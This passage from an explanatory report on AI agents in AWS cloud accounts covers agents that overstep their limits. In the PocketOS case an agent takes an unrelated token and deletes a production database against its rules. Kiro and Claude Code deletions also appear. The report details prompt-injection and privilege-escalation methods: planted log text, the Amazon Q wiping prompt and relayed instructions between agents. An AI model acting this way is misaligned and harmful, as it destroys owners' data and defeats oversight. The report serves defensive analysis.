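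Another fault could have let an outsider insert code while the toolkit was building an agent. AWS (2026) disclosed in March that versions before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned a storage bucket. The inserted code would have run in AgentCore, presumably with the agent's role, even if the developer had reviewed every line of the agent's source.

### An agent dashboard left open

Some unintended exposure comes from the software that a model writes for a new resource. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, describes a case from March 2026 in which one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately made the server public, behind a Google login, and a model had written most of the application from plain-language instructions ("vibe-coding"). The server held a key for METR's account with a model provider.

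The application had a fail-open flaw, so a fault in the login check let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the system was open to the internet for several days. Such a flaw is easy to miss because the owner gets in whether or not the check works. To find it, the researcher would have had to try the site as someone without authorized access.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of new websites for names that suggested language models or agents. These lists are public because the authorities that issue certificates for encrypted websites record each one. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its provider key, added a login key to the server to be able to return, and used the stolen provider key for three weeks. This usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

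METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice the theft. Its evaluations regularly use large amounts of model time and produce odd errors, so heavy use did not look strange. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a limit. METR was also not paying for the usage, so it received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. The stolen key worked for much longer than the site was open, so fixing the login alone would not have stopped the theft.

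Two things limited the damage: the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, and the key worked only for public models. METR found no sign that the attacker had got any further. The server belonged to the researcher, so even a complete inventory of METR's cloud resources would not have included it. METR has since tightened its rules about putting its credentials on outside machines and now reviews applications before researchers make them public.

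In a second incident, in May, a bug in METR's public website for viewing transcripts made it possible to query unpublished data. The website accepted database queries that were supposed to return only published data, and some sensitive data had ended up in the same database by mistake. Attackers were using agents to look for weaknesses in METR's systems and were scanning newly deployed services. They tried this entry point in passing but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the bug. METR had switched the service off as a precaution and restored it a few days later with the bug still there. An independent researcher eventually reported the bug.

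### How attackers find exposed AI applications

METR's attacker seems to have searched for exposed agent applications in general, and by the autumn other attackers had automated this kind of search. In November 2026, Amazon's CJ Moses reported on the company's security blog that its decoy network, MadPot, had captured requests from attackers' AI agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses.

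Amazon learned about the campaigns because the agents sent their records to decoys. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, some of the decoys imitated services that provide access to language models. When the ARTEX agents used one as their model service, they sent it their whole context, including their instructions and notes.

The largest campaign targeted keys for AI models. The agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The pooled keys then covered the cost of the model use that the agents needed to find more keys. The operators also had the agents grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. This grading resembles Manadhata and Wing's idea of damage potential, except that here the attacker measures it.

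Most of the weaknesses the agents looked for were ordinary. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known software flaws. The agents also tried to reach metadata services through forged requests, the method that had worked against AgentCore. They prioritized AI gateways, which pass requests to several model providers and so may store a key for each.

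The captured records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify every outcome, and an agent's notes may include successes that never happened. Amazon linked the campaigns to China with only moderate confidence. Cybernews writes that Amazon disrupted the activity on 5 November, but Amazon's summary gives that date only as the end of the period when its decoys captured the requests.

Attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, according to an FBI alert summarised in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The attackers targeted exposed agent dashboards, and the alert also mentions that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.

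A separate Amazon study used twelve months of MadPot data to measure how long a new system stays unnoticed. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that the median time before a new decoy received an attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest contact came after 87 seconds. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Changes in the decoys may explain part of this rise, and a decoy that imitates popular software probably attracts attention sooner than an obscure internal tool. Still, attackers could find a test server that an agent opens for only an afternoon.

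One decoy in the study also recorded what an intruder did after getting in. It imitated an MCP server with a tool that handed out false cloud credentials. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the intruder picked out this tool in 348 milliseconds and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including scheduling tasks to keep its access and mapping the account's storage and users. It spent most of its time on what the credentials could reach and little on the server where it found them. Amazon believes with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

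Some intruders do less with the access they gain. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (July 2026) reported on a compromised server that ran an AI gateway and had a role with access to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. The attacker used the server to mine cryptocurrency, which needs computing power but no cloud permissions. An intruder more interested in the role could have used the customer's models for free after the same break-in.

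Amazon tends to hold customers responsible for such cases. According to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*, when researchers described attackers using another ARTEX-based tool against AWS accounts, the company replied that its services had "operated as designed" and that the attackers had used credentials from customers' compromised applications. It advised customers to grant as few permissions as possible and to require version 2 of the metadata service. This answer is fair when the customer chose the role and exposed the application, but it is less convincing for AgentCore, because AWS's toolkit wrote the role's policy and AWS's platform used version 1.

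### A new function in the example account

In the invented shop, the operations agent has read the false diagnosis in the logs and decides to create a function that clears the orders queue. It uses permission (b) to pass the role app-migrate, which was left over from a migration, to the function.

The agent could choose this role without the attacker suggesting it, because the function has to read the orders queue and app-migrate is the only one of the three roles that allows it. An agent making a legitimate repair would probably choose the same role, which would also give the function the right to edit access policies. AWS accepts the request because permission (b) covers both the function and the role.

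The function has no public address. Its stored data is mainly the code that the agent wrote, perhaps following the visitor's planted text. The agent's policy does not allow it to delete the function, so the function will stay in the account until somebody else does. When the function runs, its code will have the permissions of app-migrate.

The function does nothing yet, because it waits for a call or an event, whereas a server would run its start-up script as soon as it launched. AWS supplies the role's temporary credentials only when the function runs, and the agent has no permission to start a function directly. The agent itself still cannot edit an access policy, but the account now contains code that could do so once something runs it, such as a connection to the orders queue.

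## What changes when an agent edits or deletes existing resources

The operations agent in the example account has created a function that nothing runs yet. A resource already in use usually has a role, a trigger, data and people who depend on it, and an agent that edits the resource can affect all of these with one request.

### Four effects of an edit

An edit can widen access to a resource, replace the code that runs under an existing role, remove a protection, or destroy data. A single request can have more than one of these effects.

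| Effect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access | Opening a server's firewall to every internet address | Outsiders need less effort to reach the server |
| Replaced code | Uploading a new version of a function | The author of the new code can use the function's role and see its data |
| Lost protection | Switching off a log, or deleting a rule that blocks traffic | An attack becomes easier to carry out or harder to notice |
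| Destroyed data | Deleting a database or the disk that holds it | The owner loses the data, sometimes along with the backups |

Manadhata and Wing's measure of attack surface captures only part of what changes when an agent edits or deletes a resource. Replacing code that runs under the same role can leave the score unchanged, even though someone else may now decide what the code does. Turning off a log doesn't raise the score, because the log was there to help defenders. Deleting a database even lowers the score, because attackers have one less thing to reach. A company therefore also has to consider the blast radius of each identity or resource, which is how much harm could follow if someone misused it.

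These edits are hard to forbid outright because each can be a correct repair. An agent may need to loosen a firewall rule that is blocking paying customers, replace faulty code, change logging settings that slow an application down, or delete an abandoned test database that still costs money. Whether an edit is harmful depends on the resource and on what else relies on it.

### Changing the code under an existing role

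A function's role is a setting that stays in place when the code changes, so new code runs with the old code's permissions.

AWS does not check the right to pass a role (PassRole) when a principal changes the code of an existing Lambda function, because the change doesn't assign a role. Someone with that right already attached the role when they deployed the function, perhaps months ago. Grzelak (2026), in *"But without PassRole it should be fine", Lambda edition*, writes that permission reviewers commonly ask whether a principal can pass roles and worry less if it can't. This works for new resources but misses changes to existing functions.

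Permission to change a function's code can therefore amount to holding the function's role. How much this is worth depends on three things:

- The role has to allow something that the principal cannot do itself. According to AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role*, the default role for a function created in the web console allows little more than writing logs. AWS warns that developers sometimes grant more than they need during development, and advises them to trim the role before the function goes into production.
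- The function has to run after the change. The principal doesn't necessarily need permission to start it, because, as the monitoring company Datadog points out, the function's legitimate triggers or schedules may run the new code.
- The code has to do something useful to whoever wrote it, such as sending data out or creating new credentials.

The earlier estimate of what a principal p can reach needs another term. Let E(p) be the set of functions whose code p can change and which will run afterwards, and let ρ(f) be the role attached to function f. The actions within p's reach are then at least

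A(p) ∪ ⋃ A(r) ∪ ⋃ A(ρ(f)), for all r in R(p) and all f in E(p)

An administrator who takes away the right to pass roles empties R(p) but leaves the last term as it was.

Changing some settings can have the same effect as adding new code. Grzelak showed that a principal with permission to change a function's settings, but not its code, could attach an extra package that ran alongside the function and obtained the credentials of the function's role. The function still returned its usual results. Grzelak recommends treating permission to change settings as equivalent to permission to change code, although many teams treat settings changes as routine maintenance.

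In the example account, permission (d) lets the operations agent change the code of existing functions, including the one that runs every night with the role app-billing. The agent's own policy does not let it read payments or start functions. But if planted text leads the agent to change the nightly function, the schedule will run the new code that night, and that code can read payments. The code could then send them to an outside address, unless the shop blocks the function's outgoing traffic.

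The agent needs this route even though permission (b) lets it pass the app-billing role to a new function. The agent would have no way to start that function, because the only trigger it can set up is a connection to the orders queue, which app-billing cannot read. The nightly function already has both the role and a schedule.

The role still limits the damage. It only allows reading payments, so the changed code could not alter or delete them. An employee might also notice the next morning if the function's normal work had not been done. The role app-web only allows reading the product list, but functions with this role handle requests from the shop's visitors, so changed code could copy whatever the visitors send. An administrator who judges permission (d) by the roles alone would miss this.

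### The Sysdig intrusion

One intrusion shows how much an attacker can gain from the permission. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs it from an AWS customer's activity logs. Brucato and Clark work for Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting such attacks. The intruder was an outsider, not the customer's own agent, and apparently used language models.

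The attack took place on 28 November 2025. The times below count from the theft of the first keys.

1. At the start, the intruder took a user's access keys from storage buckets that the customer had left open to the public. The buckets held reference material for AI models, and the intruder had been looking for bucket names typical of AI tools. The user could read most of the account and change functions, probably because the customer had created it to automate work with AI models.
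2. By minute 6, the intruder had listed much of the account's contents and tried to take on two roles named "admin" and "Administrator". Both attempts failed. According to the timeline, the intruder did manage to take on three other roles.
3. At minute 8, the intruder replaced the code of an existing function whose role had administrator rights. This took three versions. The first went after a user whose name suggested an administrator but who was not one. A later version created new access keys for a real administrator and returned them in the function's reply.
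4. At minute 11, the intruder used the administrator's account to create another user with full administrator rights.

The intruder could change and run one function with the stolen keys, which did not carry administrator rights. That function already had a much stronger role than the user had, so the intruder could use its permissions without having to pass a role.

Brucato and Clark count 19 principals in the attack by adding five users to 14 sessions, in which the intruder used six different roles. Counting each role once gives 11 identities. The higher number still matters to investigators, who have to trace each session's activity separately. Closing one way in may not be enough, since an intruder who keeps any of these identities can come back.

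The intruder checked that the customer was not logging use of the AI models available through the account, then used nine of them. They also wrote a firewall rule that let any internet address connect on any port, and rented a powerful server for about $33 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes. A file they left in the customer's storage described a function with a public address that would have given AWS credentials to anyone who visited it. They had not deployed the function when they lost access after 1 hour and 51 minutes.

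The evidence that the intruder used language models is circumstantial but fairly strong. The intruder produced code with comments and thorough error handling within minutes. One script referred to a software repository that does not exist, and one session was called "claude-session". The intruder also tried to enter accounts outside the customer's organisation, including two whose numbers were ascending and descending digits. Brucato and Clark see these as likely hallucinations, though the ascending number is a common placeholder in AWS examples, so a person could have pasted it from one.

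The intruder's speed depended partly on luck, because few functions need administrator rights. If the function's role had only allowed it to write logs, the same edit would have gained the intruder almost nothing. Brucato and Clark recommend giving functions narrower roles and limiting the right to change code to specific functions. Their advice applies equally to a company's own agents. An operations agent needs much the same permissions as the user whose credentials leaked, who could read widely and change functions. An attacker who controlled such an agent through planted text could have used the same function.

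### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Agents have also destroyed working systems without an attacker being involved. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

Grigorev was moving a small website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He used Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool that records the resources it manages in a state file. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

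Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete them.

While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, but Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would remove the duplicates with Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be simpler than deleting them one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and did not stop it.

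The command deletes the resources listed in the state file. It would have removed the duplicates if it had used the file Terraform made that evening, but it used the old file and removed the database, the network, the servers and the rest of the course platform. The automated backups disappeared too. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and AWS restored it 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account.

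Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake left the state file missing, which led only to duplicates. The damage came when the correct state file was restored during a clean-up. The command and the agent's permissions were the same with either file, so a reviewer would have had to check the state file to see what the command would delete.

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault because he let the agent run commands he should have reviewed and had not tested whether he could restore his backups. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, argues that limiting what an agent can access matters more than blocking every dangerous command. The incident supports this view, because a block on deletion would also have stopped the clean-up he had asked for, while a separate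 account for the new website would have kept the platform out of the agent's reach.

### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, part of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, stopped working in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had been involved, but Amazon publicly disputed the report.

*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, an article in The Decoder, cites a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions, and the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval.

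Infrastructure-as-code tools routinely delete and recreate a resource when a setting cannot be changed while the resource exists. This does little harm to a function that stores nothing, but it can interrupt a service that customers are using. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro carried out this kind of replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code service, but he does not name a source for this detail.

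Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through a manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, and says it received no customer inquiries. The Decoder also quotes the company as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

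The two accounts are compatible on the main points, because an engineer can have had too many permissions while an agent chose to use them badly. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted a production environment. The public evidence for the deletion therefore comes from unnamed sources, though there were several and Amazon had a chance to contradict them.

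A second incident is more disputed. The newspaper reported that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had contributed to it. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore does not rule out that an agent contributed to it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The third case involves PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies and kept its database with a cloud provider called Railway. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database. Both companies have published detailed accounts.

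In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gives the customer's side. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It took an access token from a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds.

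Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his company's services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access available, to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced one with too much access.

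Crane disagrees that suitable tokens existed, and complains that Railway did not let customers limit a token by type of operation. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists are limited by workspace, project or environment. A token for one project would have protected the customer's other projects, but it might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's database. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented this accident, provided it still allowed the work Crane needed to do with web addresses.

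Railway's website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, so PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Its customers spent a Saturday handing out rental cars without records of recent bookings. Railway later recovered all of the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

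PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, because the model may simply produce a plausible story when asked. But Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The rules evidently did not prevent the deletion, which the token made possible.

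### Whether the agent or the permissions were at fault

Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused its outage is worth taking seriously, because a role that allows deletion allows it for a person, a script or an agent. Grigorev could have typed the "destroy" command himself with the wrong state file, and a faulty script with Crane's token could have deleted the same volume. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system handled the agent's request exactly as it would have handled one from an automated deployment. In all three cases, narrower access could have prevented the damage, regardless of who or what issued the command.

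Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and none of the published accounts disproves this. Comparing agents with engineers would require knowing how many changes each group makes and how many go wrong, and nobody has published those figures for these companies. Three well-known cases are not enough to estimate a rate, partly because newspapers are more likely to report a deletion by an agent than one by an engineer.

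Such accidents can happen without an agent, but an agent can make them more likely, most clearly because it chooses its own actions. A script with an overly broad role uses only the permissions its author wrote it to use, whereas an agent can use any permission it has if that seems to help with the task. In the PocketOS case, the agent even looked for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Mistakes in access settings that would have gone unnoticed for years can therefore cause damage the first time an agent meets an obstacle.

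The agent's choices are not always worse than a person's. Grigorev's agent recommended separating the two projects, which would have protected the course platform, but he overruled it. Abdelwahab argues that people usually know why they are running a command and stop to ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on. That argument fits the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, but Railway had a reason to emphasize the agent's role, since its own interface had allowed an immediate deletion.

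Speed alone matters less, because scripts are fast too, but an agent may both choose an action and carry it out within seconds, before anyone can check it. Grigorev was watching his agent and caught the first mistake, when Terraform listed resources that should already have existed. He missed the replacement of the state file, which was one small step among many. He also saw the agent announce the final command and thought it reasonable, so an approval request would probably not have helped unless it had listed what the command would delete.

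Agents also often inherit the rights of the person who uses them. A company that gives an experienced engineer broad access relies partly on the engineer's judgement, and often on a colleague's approval. An agent that works under the engineer's identity gets the access without that judgement. The cloud provider also cannot easily apply stricter limits to the agent alone, because the agent and the engineer send requests as the same principal. If the Financial Times' sources are right, this happened at AWS, and "user error" is an incomplete description, because the way the company deployed Kiro gave the agent the engineer's excess permissions.

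Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, criticises Amazon for pressing its staff to use AI tools and then blaming them for not supervising them properly. His tone is mocking, but he identifies a real weakness in Amazon's defence. By default, Kiro asks a person for authorisation, and that person becomes responsible for whatever they authorise. Holding them responsible is reasonable only if they can see what the action will do and have time to check it.

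Taking away an agent's permissions does not remove its influence either. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious failures within a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an AI agent drew inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki. According to Amazon's explanation, as recounted by Quinn, an engineer followed such advice in one of the incidents, and none of the incidents involved code written by AI. The engineer made the change with their own permissions, acting on the agent's mistaken advice.

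The invented shop avoids one of these problems because its operations agent has its own policy instead of an administrator's rights. The agent cannot delete the payments itself, even if it concludes that doing so would fix a fault. But permission (d) covers every existing function, including the nightly one. If an employee asks the agent to find out why a report is late, the agent may overwrite working code with a faulty version, and the shop will need a copy of the old code to undo the change.

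## How triggers carry an agent's action to other services

In the example account, the operations agent has created a function with a powerful role but has no permission to start it. An agent that can set off or create a trigger can get code to run without permission to run it directly.

### Whose permissions apply at each step

Suppose an agent puts a message on a queue, and a function connected to the queue processes it.

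1. The agent sends the message. AWS checks whether the agent may write to this queue.
2. Lambda reads the message from the queue. It does this with the permissions of the function's role.
3. Lambda runs the function and hands it the message. If the function then sends requests of its own, AWS checks them against the role's permissions.

AWS never checks whether the agent could have sent the function's requests itself. The agent's permissions matter only in the first step.

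The second step also limits which connections are possible. In AWS's example of a function that responds to database changes, the customer must give the function's own role permission to read those changes. Without that permission, AWS refuses to create the trigger, as a customer reported in *Cannot attach Trigger to DynamoDB Table*, a question on AWS's help forum.

Other triggers also change the identity, although the details differ.

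| What the agent does | What acts next | Whose permissions it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a message to a queue | A function connected to the queue | The function's role |
| Uploads a file | A function that processes new files | The function's role |
| Commits or proposes a code change | A build or deployment pipeline | The pipeline's role and any tokens it holds |
| Sets a schedule | A function or job, at the set time | The role of the function or job |

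If a company revokes an agent's permissions, the agent can no longer create schedules or queue connections, but the existing ones still trigger functions, which run under their own roles. Somebody has to find and remove these schedules and connections separately.

### What has to run the function

A privilege escalation path is a sequence of permitted actions that leaves a principal with permissions nobody gave it. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of such paths in AWS and lists the conditions for each one. A path that changes a function's code, for example, requires something to run the function afterwards.

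The catalogue treats the ways of starting a function as variants of one path. For a new function with a passed role, it has separate entries for calling the function directly, connecting it to a queue or similar source, and permitting others to call it. An existing function may also have a trigger already. The same code can therefore be harmless or serious:

| What runs the function | What the principal needs in addition | Result |
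|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | The code does nothing |
| A direct call | Permission to call the function | The principal can run the code at once |
| A queue connection | Permission to create the connection, and a role that can read the queue | The next message runs the code |
| A call by somebody else | Permission to change who may call the function | Another identity, possibly outside the account, can run the code |
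| An existing trigger or schedule | Nothing | The code runs at the next event or set time |

An administrator can read the principal's policy to see whether the principal can call a function directly, create new connections to it or change who may call it. Existing triggers don't appear in that policy, so the administrator also has to check how each function is set up. The result can change if someone adds a trigger later. If an agent edits an unused function in March and an engineer schedules it in June, the agent's code starts running in June.

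Some triggers are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary use of an application. Tenable's *An unexpected implication of Lambda privileges* gives the example of AWS Amplify, a platform for building apps, which uses functions to customise how users sign in. An agent with permission to edit these functions could change the sign-in process, and the new code would run the next time a user signed in.

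### The next order in the shop

The shop's agent now uses permission (c) to connect its new function to the orders queue. AWS accepts the connection because the function's role, app-migrate, can read the queue.

If orders are already waiting, the function runs immediately. Otherwise, it runs when the next customer buys something and the website puts the order on the queue. Lambda reads the order with the permissions of app-migrate and starts the function's code. If the code follows the visitor's planted text, it can edit an access policy, for instance to let the agent read payments. The policy can change even though the customer only placed an order and the agent never sent a request to edit it.

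The visitor who planted the text can run the code whenever they choose by placing an order, without waiting for another customer. The order can also carry data for the code to use. The queue that let outsiders send orders to the shop now also lets them send input to code that can edit access policies.

An employee may first notice that orders are missing. Lambda deletes a message from the queue once a function has processed it successfully, so some orders may never reach the program that normally handles them. The shop could then spend a day looking for the orders before anyone checks its access policies.

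### What the agent's log leaves out

A record of the agent's own requests would show that it read the logs, created a function and connected it to the orders queue. The policy change would appear elsewhere, under a session of the app-migrate role. To trace the policy change back to the agent, an investigator has to work out which function was using the role, find the request that created the function, and then find out what the agent had read before sending that request.

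Podala Narasimha lists untraceability as a separate threat, defined as the inability to link an action to the person who requested it, the prompt and the approval. The paper recommends a single trace covering the request, the model's calls, the agent's tool calls and the resulting control-plane actions. In the shop, this trace would have to continue through the queue, or it would end when the agent connected the function.

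Sometimes the effect appears in another company's logs. After attackers misused its build service, CodeBuild, AWS (2025) advised customers to check their code repository logs, such as those on GitHub, for unusual activity by the credentials they had given to CodeBuild. A customer who checked only the activity in its AWS account could have missed a change to its source code.

### The Amazon Q Developer extension

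The attack that prompted this advice put a destructive prompt into a public release of an AI coding assistant. The assistant was Amazon Q Developer, in the form of an extension for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) and the CodeBuild bulletin together explain how it happened:

1. An outsider submitted a pull request, which is a proposed code change, to a public repository. People who submit pull requests do not need permission to change the repository themselves.
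2. The pull request triggered an automatic build. The build ran the outsider's code in an environment that also held an access token for the repository, and the code extracted the token from memory.
3. The token had more access than it should have had. The outsider used it to commit malicious code to the extension's repository.
4. The release process automatically included this commit in version 1.84.0 of the extension, which AWS distributed to users.

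*Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the commit to 13 July and the release to 17 July. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the prompt told the assistant to restore the user's machine to "a near-factory state". The prompt covered cloud resources as well as local files. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that it included commands to delete storage buckets and user identities and to shut down servers. On a machine with working AWS credentials, the assistant could have run these commands with the user's permissions.

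AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped the prompt from taking effect, so it made no changes to any customer's environment. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* adds that the planted code did run when a user opened the extension, but the error stopped it from successfully calling the Amazon Q command-line program. The attacker's mistake protected users, since the release had already passed whatever checks AWS had in place. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

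Outside researchers have added details that AWS has not confirmed. CyberInsider describes a reconstruction by Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, in which the script that fetched the prompt ran only in production builds, so automated tests would not have encountered it. Bargury also told The Stack that the weakness affected more repositories than the two AWS named, and that nobody outside AWS had found the pull requests that extracted the token. The public evidence for the second step therefore comes mainly from AWS.

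The outsider could only propose changes, but a pull request was enough to gain access to the build service's token, which had permission to make them. AWS has since made it harder to extract tokens from memory in some builds, but warns that builds can still reach anything in their environment. It strongly recommends against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors.

Such a rule depends on correctly identifying trusted contributors. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes four AWS repositories whose filters failed to do this. The filters checked a contributor's account number against a pattern that also matched longer numbers containing a trusted one, so a filter meant for account 1234 would also accept account 991234. Researchers from the security company Wiz obtained a matching number and showed that they could commit code to one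 repository. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness. The shop's "app-" pattern is similarly too broad.

Even a correct filter offers little protection against a company's own agent, because the company would probably list the agent as a trusted contributor. If planted text leads the agent to propose a harmful change, the build starts as usual. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents make changes through pull requests where possible, so that people can review and reverse them. This is good advice if the powerful steps wait for the review, but in the Amazon Q case the build ran the proposed code before anyone had accepted it.

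### Loops and fan-out

A triggered job can cause further events. If a function writes its results to the queue that started it, each run causes another. AWS has introduced protection against such loops. According to its *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, a common cause is code that uses the same value for the source and the destination.

Lambda attaches a counter to each event and raises it when the function passes the event on. After about 16 runs in one chain, it stops the next run. This protection is on by default, and since August 2026 AWS (2026) has offered it in all its commercial regions. It has several gaps:

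- It covers loops through queues, file storage and two messaging services, as well as functions that call each other. It does not detect loops that pass through other services, such as the database service DynamoDB.
- The function has to use a recent enough version of AWS's programming library, which updates the counter.
- Customers can switch it off for a function. An agent trying to fix a function that Lambda keeps stopping might do this if its permissions allow it.
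- Emails and dashboard notices can arrive three and a half hours after Lambda stops a loop, although a metric records it immediately.

Stopping long chains does not prevent fan-out, in which each run starts several others. If every run starts k more and each branch keeps its own count, the number of runs over 16 generations is

1 + k + k² + … + k¹⁵ = (k¹⁶ − 1) / (k − 1)

This comes to 65,535 runs for k = 2 and about 21.5 million for k = 3. AWS's published prices are $0.20 per million requests, plus $0.0000166667 per second for each gigabyte of memory a function uses on a standard processor. A one-second run with one gigabyte of memory therefore costs about $0.0000169.

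| Case | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each run starts two more, for 16 generations | 65,535 | $1.11 |
| Each run starts three more, for 16 generations | 21.5 million | $363 |
| An undetected loop, one run at a time, for a day | 86,400 | $1.46 |
| An undetected loop with 1,000 runs at a time, for a day | 86.4 million | $1,457 |

These figures leave out queue charges and the monthly free allowance, which is worth just under $7. With k = 3, a cut-off one generation later would triple the cost to about $1,090.

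A simple loop is cheap, and a company could overlook it for months. The cost rises quickly when the runs multiply or when each run does something expensive. The server that the intruder rented in the Sysdig case cost about $33 an hour, as much as the one-at-a-time loop would cost in 22 days. If a function launched such a server on every run, the servers would soon cost far more than the function itself. AWS recommends alarms for unusual spending and unusual numbers of runs.

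A loop can also stop other functions from running. An account can run only a limited number of functions at once, and AWS warns that a loop can use up all of this capacity. The functions behind the shop's website could then fail to run, and customers would see errors.

An agent can be part of a loop. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes repairs that repeatedly restart or resize a system. For example, an alert might start an agent whenever a website produces too many errors. The agent restarts the web server, the restart causes more errors, and the errors set off another alert. AWS does not list alerts or agents among what its loop detection covers, so the detection would probably not stop this loop. Each round also uses a language model, which can cost far more than a function that runs for one second.

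### Agents that call other agents

Some agents hand part of their work to other agents. The Agent2Agent protocol, for example, is a standard way for agents to send each other messages and find out what each can do. A message from one agent to another works much like a trigger, because the second agent acts with its own permissions.

Suppose a company has one agent that can only read logs and another that can only deploy fixes. An attacker who plants a false diagnosis in the logs could still cause a change, because the first agent may include the diagnosis in its report and the second may then carry out the recommended fix. Podala Narasimha counts this relaying of planted instructions as a threat, along with rogue agents that pretend to be trusted ones.

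The relayed text may also be more convincing than the original. The first agent may rewrite the diagnosis and add true details, as the agent in Pasquini and colleagues' test did when it looked up the server version. The second agent then receives a plausible report from a fellow agent and may never see the suspicious log entry. This weakens one of the more successful defences in LogJack, which was to tell agents to report problems without fixing them. That instruction protects the account only if a person reads the report before anything acts on it. Shah tested single agents, so the results do not show how often a second agent would follow such a report.

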